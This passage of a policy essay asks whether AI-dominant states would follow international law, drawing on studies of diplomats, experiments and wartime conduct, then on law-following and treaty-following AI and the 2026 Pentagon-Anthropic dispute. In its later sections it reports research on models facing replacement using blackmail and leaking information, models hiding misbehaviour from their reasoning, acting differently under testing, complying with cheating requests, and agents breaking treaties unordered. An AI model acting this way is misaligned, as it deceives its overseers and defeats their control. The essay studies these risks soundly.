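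Norms may not have been the only restraint before 2002, since a diplomat's own government could have punished him. Fisman and Miguel found little sign that governments did so. Diplomats who collected many tickets early on did not leave New York sooner, and a former city official recalled that missions rarely if ever punished anyone over parking. But diplomats whose countries received American economic aid left about half as many tickets unpaid as other diplomats. Fisman and Miguel attribute this to goodwill, though a government that depends on American money also has a practical reason not to annoy the United States.

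An earlier draft, *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel 2006), reports that unpaid tickets fell by roughly 80% for a time after the attacks of September 2001, with especially sharp falls for countries with large Muslim populations. The parking law had not changed. Fisman and Miguel speculate that the reasons may have included fear of police harassment and bad publicity. So even these diplomats, whom the city could not fine, were under some outside pressure.

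### Restraint that fades

The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more tickets they left unpaid. Fisman and Miguel put the increase at 8.4% for each extra month, although their results table gives time in logarithms, which would imply a much slower rise. They are less certain about whose behavior worsened fastest. In the published article it was diplomats from less corrupt countries, who started from a very low level, but the difference was not statistically significant in one of their checks, and the 2006 draft had reported the opposite.

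Jensenius and Wood (2016), in *Caught in the Act but Not Punished*, reanalysed the records from before the crackdown. They expected a diplomat's conduct to depend less on corruption in general than on whether powerful people in his country were used to answering to the law. They sorted 1,995 diplomats into four groups on that basis.

| How the law treats powerful people at home | Examples | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per month | Never left a ticket unpaid | Averaged more than one a month |
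|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost always holds them to account | Germany, Japan, Uruguay | 0.14 | 92% | 1% |
| usually holds them to account | Italy, South Korea, Argentina | 0.70 | 77% | 6% |
| depends on their connections | India, Russia, Albania | 1.06 | 80% | 9% |
| rarely touches them | Egypt, Kuwait, China | 1.91 | 61% | 17% |

Most diplomats in every group always paid, including those who had grown up watching powerful people ignore the law. A minority of heavy offenders accounts for much of the difference between the groups' averages.

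Few diplomats left tickets unpaid in their first three months. Those from the two groups with the weakest rule of law then began leaving them unpaid more often, while those from the other two groups took between six months and a year to do the same. Jensenius and Wood call this "constraint decay". Diplomats may learn that nothing happens from their own unpaid tickets or from seeing colleagues get away with it. Repeat offenders from the most law-abiding group waited about eight months on average between their first and second offences and five between the second and third. The shorter gap may reflect a habit breaking down, but the group had only 34 repeat offenders, and those who offended quickly were the most likely to reach a third offence before they went home.

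So norms were enough to keep most of these officials within the rules, and a believable penalty then changed the conduct of nearly all the others. Neither result is strong evidence about war or treaties. Illegal parking saves a diplomat some time and money, whereas a state that breaks a treaty might gain territory or a military advantage, and a norm strong enough to prevent illegal parking may not prevent that. The parking results could also understate how well norms hold in serious matters, because someone who readily blocks a driveway might still refuse to order an unlawful killing.

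Parking also differs from treaties in how many people have to comply. Even in the most law-abiding group, about one diplomat in 13 left a ticket unpaid, which causes a city little trouble. But a president can break a treaty alone, so a country where 12 people in 13 would keep it is still unreliable if one of the others is elected president.

### Cooperation in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can remove punishment completely and then restore it for the same people. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, did this with 112 participants in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. If all four contributed everything, each finished with 32 tokens. If one member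 kept all 20 tokens while the others contributed everything, that member finished with 44.

The participants played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish each other. Some groups played the punishment rounds first. After seeing what the others had contributed, a member could pay to reduce someone else's earnings by 10% or more. A selfish player would never do so, and had even less reason to in the sessions where the groups changed every round, since any improvement in the offender's behaviour would benefit strangers.

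Without punishment, cooperation collapsed. By the last round, between 53% and 75% of participants were contributing nothing, and the rest contributed little. When punishment was possible, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the available tokens, and in groups that kept the same members, 82.5% of participants contributed everything in the final round.

People were therefore willing to pay to punish someone who took advantage of others, and Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. Governments and their citizens might feel the same anger at an AI-dominant state, but that state would be like a player whose earnings the others cannot reduce. Its own judges, legislators and voters could still impose a penalty, and the experiment gives some reason to expect a few of them to try even if doing so hurt them. But punishers sometimes choose the wrong target. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian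 Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world, people in some places also punished those who had contributed generously, and punishment increased cooperation much less there.

Fehr and Gächter's participants had no time to form habits before the punishment stopped. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand studied what happens when people learn to cooperate in a setting where it benefits them and then enter one where it does not. Their participants first played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In one version, a pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another round, so someone who cheated would probably suffer for it. In the other, the chance was one in eight, and cheating left a player better off.

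Everyone then played anonymous games with no future rounds, in which selfish behaviour had no consequences. Among 96 participants in the first experiment, those from the cooperative setting were more generous, even in a game where the other person had no move to make, so they cannot have been hoping for anything in return. In a second experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting were more willing to pay to punish selfishness. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting payments so that the cooperators would not be richer, and they replicated the generosity result online with people who were not students.

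The effect was much weaker among participants who did well on a test of whether people stop to question their first answer. An official handling a routine request may act from habit, but a cabinet considering whether to seize a strait will think about it for weeks. Habits learned under enforcement would therefore probably protect small obligations better than large ones. The experiment measured behaviour immediately after the first games, so it cannot show how long such habits last.

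### How enemies treat each other in war

The stakes are much higher in war, where enemies can hardly threaten each other with lost trade or a bad reputation, but each can usually answer a violation with one of its own. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, examined how states treated their enemies in interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He and Hyeran Jo graded each side's conduct towards each enemy on issues such as prisoners, civilians, bombing and chemical weapons. Of the 947 cases with direct evidence, 41% were graded as full compliance, 32% as high, 21% as low and 6% as none.

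Each side's conduct closely matched its enemy's. On a four-level scale, the two sides were at most one level apart in over 90% of cases. Morrow estimates that when one side broke a rule first, the chance that the other responded by breaking it too within five days was about five in six.

The two sides' conduct matched more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the book that grew out of this work, repeats Morrow's example of German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of Western soldiers died, compared with 57% of Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners, while the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazi leadership regarded Slavs as inferior and planned for millions of them to starve, so ratification can explain only part of the difference. The Soviet Union also held German prisoners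 and could retaliate against them, but this did not protect Soviet prisoners.

The cases closest to AI dominance are those in which one side could not retaliate. Morrow looked for conflicts in which one side behaved much worse than his model predicted and the other much better. He found three, and in two of them the better-behaved side lacked the means to respond. Italy could do little about Allied submarine attacks on its merchant ships, and North Korea could not retaliate when American-led UN forces bombed its cities. In a wider search, he found only seven cases in which a side chose restraint despite frequent major violations by its enemy, and all seven concerned the treatment of wounded soldiers. He concludes that one-sided moral restraint is very rare.

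Civilians were the worst-protected group in the data. Morrow attributes this to every armed soldier having the opportunity to harm them and to their often being unable to hit back. Other countries would be similarly unable to hit back against an AI-dominant state.

Even so, fear of retaliation probably does not fully explain the pattern. Morrow acknowledges that when both sides keep a rule, the data cannot show whether they feared each other or would have kept it anyway. His grades also cover a whole war, so they do not record which side responded to which act. Some of the matching may also be a way of following the law. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) explains that these rules traditionally bound a state only towards enemies with the same commitments, and let it suspend them if the enemy broke them first. A state that stopped complying for that reason could believe it was still acting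 lawfully.

The behaviour of democracies is the best evidence that something inside the state mattered too. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies were more likely to comply with treaties they had ratified, while ratification made no difference to other states. In the later analysis, only the issue at stake and the enemy's conduct had larger effects than ratification by a democracy. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because they carried out most of the large bombing campaigns and no treaty on bombing was in force. Democracies therefore seem to have been responding to a legal commitment more than to a general dislike of cruelty. Morrow cannot tell whether their leaders feared the voters or respected the law, but either would be a restraint from inside the state.

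There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, some of the restraint may come from other countries. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that states at war spare civilians when they expect third countries to coerce them if they don't, and no third country could coerce an AI-dominant state. Second, voters' demands may depend on what they expect the enemy to do. A survey experiment in Chilton, *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, gives qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

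Morrow's results on military strength are a little more hopeful. Stronger states tended to commit somewhat more violations, but this tendency nearly disappeared when both sides had ratified the treaty. However, he compared states with ordinary differences in strength, where the weaker army could usually still take prisoners.

### Decay and renewal

In the first section's inequality, a fully dominant state keeps a rule only if the internal cost of breaking it, *n*, is at least as large as the gain. The parking study suggests that *n* may shrink once people learn that nothing happens to violators. Suppose it loses a share *d* of its value each year and regains an amount *a* from whatever renews people's commitment to the rule:

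next year's *n* = (1 − *d*) × this year's *n* + *a*.

Like the earlier illustrations, this one uses invented numbers. The table starts from *n* = 3 and sets *d* at 0.2, so *n* falls by a fifth each year unless something replaces what is lost.

| Year | No renewal (*a* = 0) | Half renewal (*a* = 0.3) | Full renewal (*a* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
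| 2 | 1.92 | 2.46 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 2.11 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.99 | 3.00 |

With no renewal, *n* falls below 2 in the second year, and a breach worth 2 becomes advantageous. With half renewal, this takes five years. In the long run, *n* settles at *a* divided by *d*, which is 1.5 with half renewal and 3 with full renewal. Recovery is also slow. After five years without renewal, it would take four years of full renewal to raise *n* above 2 again.

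A state on the middle path would keep refusing the breach worth 2 for four years after it became dominant. Other governments might reasonably conclude that its internal restraints were working, but its record in those years would be little evidence of how it would behave in the fifth.

Real restraint may not decay so smoothly. Most diplomats in New York never left a ticket unpaid however long they stayed, so *d* may be close to zero for many people and high for a few. A state's internal restraint would then level off above zero, unless those few were in charge. Conduct can also improve suddenly when the political mood changes, as it did when unpaid tickets fell after September 2001, though that improvement did not last.

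Training, courts and elections could all supply renewal. Armies train new recruits in the laws of war every year, and an AI-dominant state could continue to do so. But its instructors would lose one of their most practical arguments, that soldiers who treat prisoners well can expect the same if the enemy captures them. Courts renew a rule whenever they apply it against the government, and dominance abroad would not stop them from doing so. But they need someone with the right to sue, and foreign victims often lack that right. Elections can bring in a government that wants to restore a rule, as Britain's did in 2024, or one that campaigned against it, which would make *a* negative for a few years.

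Dominance would damage dealings with other states more than any other source of renewal. An AI-dominant state could still send officials to meet their foreign colleagues, but the officials would soon notice that nothing depended on the meetings. If such dealings supply half of all renewal, losing them would put the state on the middle path in the table.

Life at home might make up some of the loss. Officials of a dominant state would still live under domestic law, with contracts, police and courts. Peysakhovich and Rand found that people carry habits from such settings into others where nobody can punish them. Jensenius and Wood suggest that these habits fade more slowly in people who keep close ties to home. In their example, an American student below the American drinking age is less likely to drink in Mexico if she visits with members of her church than if she goes alone. They could not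 test this on the diplomats because the records contained nothing about the diplomats' ties to home. If they are right, legislators and judges, who spend nearly all their time under domestic law, should keep their respect for rules longer than the officials and officers who use the state's power abroad.

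## When AI systems do the work of officials

Restraints inside a state work through officials, who absorb a rule, object when a minister wants to break it, and delay, leak or resign if he insists. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. The US military started using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US official who thought the Trump administration wanted machines to replace the government's human workforce: "Everything that can be machine-automated will be."

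An AI-dominant state would have the world's best AI systems and plenty of reasons to use them in government. How well it followed international law would then depend partly on what those systems did when a leader ordered something illegal.

### Four steps of a decision

Suppose a government is considering a strike on a foreign port that may be handling illegal weapons. Analysts gather the facts, lawyers assess whether the strike would be legal, departments draft and agree on an order, and the armed forces carry it out. AI systems could eventually do most of the work at each step.

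AI systems could greatly improve fact-gathering. A system that reviews every intercepted message and satellite image might notice a clinic beside the target that a tired analyst had missed. But Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, warn that even fairly simple systems used in military targeting can be prone to sycophancy, or fitting answers to what the user already believes. A president who had already decided that there was an armed conflict might get the evidence he wanted. Human analysts sometimes tell leaders what they want to hear too, but one of them may later tell a legislator or a journalist what happened.

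Every commander could get AI legal advice at any hour, which would answer Hegseth's complaint that military lawyers were too far from the field. The advice might also be good. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, earned average to superior scores, though the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

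Legal review by AI would produce less disagreement. Five human lawyers who review an order separately may notice different problems, but five copies of one model will tend to miss the same ones. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take over legal work. An AI adviser is also much easier to replace than a lawyer. When Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, the public heard about it and Congress passed a law in response. An official who dislikes a model's answer can reword the question and may get a different one, because models remain sensitive to small changes in wording. Nobody else will know about the first answer unless someone keeps and reads the records.

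AI systems would make drafting faster and could check each draft against every treaty in force. But slow drafting gives each department that has to clear a text a chance to object to it. Officials may also grow attached to a treaty they helped to write, as the early GATT negotiators did, and they are less likely to feel that way about a text that a machine wrote quickly.

In the last step, AI systems that control drones or break into networks could apply targeting rules more consistently than frightened or angry soldiers. But using them in place of soldiers also removes people who might refuse illegal orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that when many AI agents share a task, each may find its own part legal even though the whole operation is not. Large human organisations have the same problem, but a person who works out what the operation is for can still speak up.

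Automation also shortens the time available for objections. American officials, legislators and judges took more than three years to undo much of the policy on harsh interrogation. If a government can plan and complete an operation in a day, people in those positions will learn of it only when it is over. Speed could also help a state obey the law if its leader wanted operations checked, since an AI system could review an urgent strike that human lawyers would have no time to examine.

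### Fewer people to persuade

O'Keefe and colleagues make the most general argument that automation removes a check. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. Workers in the wider economy can also resist, which makes a coup less rewarding. If the leader can replace these people with "AI henchmen", systems that are loyal to him and indifferent to the law, he needs far fewer allies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a similar argument in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*.

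The argument is about seizing power at home, and it applies less strongly to breaking treaties. Many soldiers who would refuse to arrest their own parliament would probably help break a fishing agreement. But an operation that kills foreigners or seizes territory also needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

Suppose an illegal operation needs 40 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If obedient AI systems replace 36 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. One refusal or report may not stop the operation, but it may alert someone who can.

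Officials also hesitate because they could face punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the law does not treat the system as a person and the state may be immune. A government that used AI systems for the boat strikes would have had fewer troops to reassure about prosecution.

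Maas and Olasunkanmi expect AI henchmen to break treaties more readily than human officials because the systems would have no moral objections, would be less likely to leak, and would not worry about foreign sanctions or their careers. They might also break a treaty without an order if they calculated that their government would benefit. Other countries could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach. In an AI-dominant state, this deniability would be most useful at home, where a leader could tell voters that the machine had acted on its own.

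### Building the rules into the machine

Automation could also have the opposite effect. If the 36 AI systems in the example above reliably refused illegal orders, the operation would fail even if all four remaining people were willing to take part.

O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems law-following AI. They would be loyal to the person or organisation they work for, but would refuse to break the law on its behalf. This is close to what Koh calls obedience. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished people who take the law as a guide to conduct from people who only weigh the penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to behave like the first group, whether or not a machine can really accept a rule. They think the law should bar agents from sensitive government jobs unless developers can demonstrate that their agents follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI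 Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that agents must follow the law even when someone instructs them to break it.

Keeping AI out of government would be a simpler solution, but O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical because citizens would miss out on better services, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might automate anyway. The last reason would be weak in an AI-dominant state, which could move more slowly than its rivals without losing its dominance.

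Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the idea to international law. Their treaty-following AI would carry out a government's instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. They focus on new treaties about AI, though the method might later extend to older treaties. The method would rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts.

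Suppose two countries agree not to attack each other's power grids, and both promise to use only AI agents that follow the treaty. One country's defence ministry then tells an agent to find weaknesses in the other's power grid. The agent would proceed roughly as follows.

1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal and in each step it plans. Reading public engineering reports raises none, but placing hidden software in a control room might.
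2. It finds the relevant article and works out what "attack" could plausibly mean there.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty names, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the step is to be a breach, say 30%, and compares this with the risk that the treaty allows, say 5%.
5. Since 30% is too high, it refuses to place the software and may suggest a lawful alternative.

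It would be impractical for an agent to research the law before every small action. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that it could rely on a rough sense of when a legal question is serious, much as people do, or look up how other agents had handled similar cases.

If this worked, it would address the commitment problem that Delaney describes. Maas and Olasunkanmi think treaty-following agents could make a leading country's promise to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. The restraint would operate inside the dominant state, so it would not depend on anyone's ability to punish that state.

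It might also fade less than the New York diplomats' restraint did. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that AI agents normally run on a frozen model, whose internal settings do not change while it works. Such an agent would not become more lawless merely because past breaches went unpunished. But the government could weaken or drop the rule in each new version.

### Whether the stated reasons control the action

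Osmond and Jego mainly object that a model's chain of thought does not control what it does. They argue that a language model predicts text, and that a passage that sounds like legal reasoning does not prevent the model from acting on the outside world. They call relying on such reasoning "merely advanced prompt engineering". They would rather use conventional software controls to limit which networks, files and tools an agent can reach.

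Maas and Olasunkanmi accept much of the evidence behind this worry. They cite experiments by the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law. The models correctly described how a lawyer should identify a custom, and their answers looked plausible. But further questioning showed that they had not used that method and had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by charities. In other experiments, researchers penalised models for writing openly about misbehaviour, and the models learned to leave it out of their chain of thought.

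Software controls are better for clear rules. If a treaty forbids any access to foreign power grids, engineers can block the connection, and the agent's reasoning hardly matters. But no access setting can determine whether a strike is proportionate. Rules like that have to be interpreted in each case. Maas and Olasunkanmi think governments might accept an agent that reliably reaches the right answers even if nobody fully understands how. They compare this to human judges, whose private reasoning nobody can inspect either. The comparison is partly fair, but governments would have to establish the agent's reliability by testing it, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

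In 2025 John Mavi and colleagues gave eight leading models requests that plainly violated the laws of war. Most of the models refused, though more technical requests and requests for computer code exposed weaknesses. The test was easy in one respect, because a real order is more likely to come with a legal opinion saying that it is lawful, as the order for the boat strikes did.

Two other sets of results are less encouraging. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people delegated tasks to a person or a machine, and the machines were much more likely to comply with requests to cheat. They also describe simulations in which models facing replacement used blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct instructions not to. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the rates are probably out of date. But the results are still a reason to test any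 system on illegal orders before giving it an official's job, and to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

### Who interprets the treaty, and who can retrain the model

Even an agent that follows a treaty perfectly has to follow someone's interpretation of it. Maas and Olasunkanmi distinguish the best interpretation, which a neutral judge would choose, from a defensible one, which a government's lawyer might prefer. They doubt that states would want agents that ignored national interests when choosing between defensible interpretations. For example, an agent following the Reagan administration's interpretation of the ABM Treaty in the 1980s would have helped to test the lasers that the traditional interpretation prohibited.

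One proposal is for the treaty to create a tribunal whose rulings the AI agents must follow. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents on both sides had the same guidance. It would help most while both sides still needed the treaty. An AI-dominant state could ignore the tribunal, but it would have to change its agents to do so.

A state could also try to shift the meaning of a treaty without altering the agents. International lawyers interpret treaties partly by looking at how states have applied them, and an agent might search for such evidence online. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network of websites that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. Agents could avoid this danger by consulting only an agreed set of authenticated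 records.

The most serious difficulty is that a government in control of its AI systems can remove the treaty from their instructions, train a new version without it, or use a different model for the forbidden task. Other countries would have to verify which models it was running, perhaps by monitoring data centres or checking that nobody had altered an approved model. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss several such methods, but they all require the state's cooperation or enough pressure to obtain it, and an AI-dominant state would be immune to pressure.

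In the first section's inequality, suppose the internal cost of breaking a treaty is 10 when a government's AI systems refuse to help, because the government would have to find and persuade thousands of people to do the work. If it could make the systems obey by retraining them, at an internal cost of 1, then the internal cost of the breach is only 1. Treaty-following AI is therefore only as strong as the obstacles to changing it, much as a treaty with an easy exit clause is only as strong as the obstacles to leaving.

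### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over limits of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept this language. Anthropic refused two days later.

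The government could have stopped buying Claude, but it went much further, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that the label is meant mainly for foreign spies, terrorists and other hostile actors, and that no government had applied it to an American company before.

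The administration argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic and, Lawfare reports, feared that the company had built undisclosed limits into its products. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations.

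This is a serious argument. Government lawyers who block an operation are at least applying laws that elected officials made, whereas Anthropic chose its two limits itself and no voter had approved them. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it will not stop working halfway through a battle.

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for protected speech and had denied it a fair process. In its petition to the appeals court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company said the court's ruling against it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The Pentagon could have taken the milder step of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

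The government had used two different statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed.

| | Designation under a defence procurement law | Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | blocked the measures on 26 March | refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
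| Main ruling | set the designation aside on 27 August | upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

Judge Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, noticed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after declaring it dangerous. She wrote that this was hard to reconcile with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explain that the majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

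On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the conflicting decisions seem to leave the company about where it stood after a similar split in April. MeriTalk reported then that Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

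The dispute is imperfect evidence about treaty-following AI because the limits came from a contract, not a treaty. As worded, "any lawful use" leaves room for a model that refuses unlawful uses, but Trump's 2025 order leaves it to him and the attorney general to decide what is lawful, and by that standard the boat strikes are lawful. A model that accepted the government's view of the law would have helped with the strikes, while one that applied an independent view might have refused. Its supplier could then have been accused, as Anthropic was, of keeping control over military operations.

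The government's reaction also suggests that a supplier can keep limits on its model only while the government has no good substitute. Anthropic could refuse, sue and win in one court, but it could not make the Pentagon keep using a model with limits. This happened while the United States still had strong rivals and needed allies.

### When automation would preserve legal habits

Legal habits are most likely to survive automation if the rules are built into the systems before the state becomes dominant, and if the executive cannot remove them alone. Congress could, for example, require the government's AI agents to follow a particular treaty, forbid changes to that requirement without its consent, and have an independent body test each new version. This would answer the best argument against Anthropic, since elected legislators would have set the limits. A president might still defy the statute,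 but that would put him in a dispute with Congress, as defying the law on leaving NATO would. The statute would work better if the agents had to report illegal orders to legislators or inspectors as well as refuse them. Otherwise a president could keep trying different systems until one complied.

Automation would probably end those habits if a leader could choose the model, write its instructions and replace it in secret. The systems might keep citing treaties in every memo, much as the military kept consulting lawyers during the boat strikes, while applying whatever interpretation the leader had given them.

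Even then, the leader would need some engineers to retrain the model, and they could refuse or leak an order to remove its ban on attacking hospitals, as a military lawyer could. Automation therefore moves part of the check on the leader from lawyers and soldiers to the staff of AI companies and government computing offices. There are far fewer of these staff, and most have no training in international law and no statute protecting their advice. Their number could shrink further as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.
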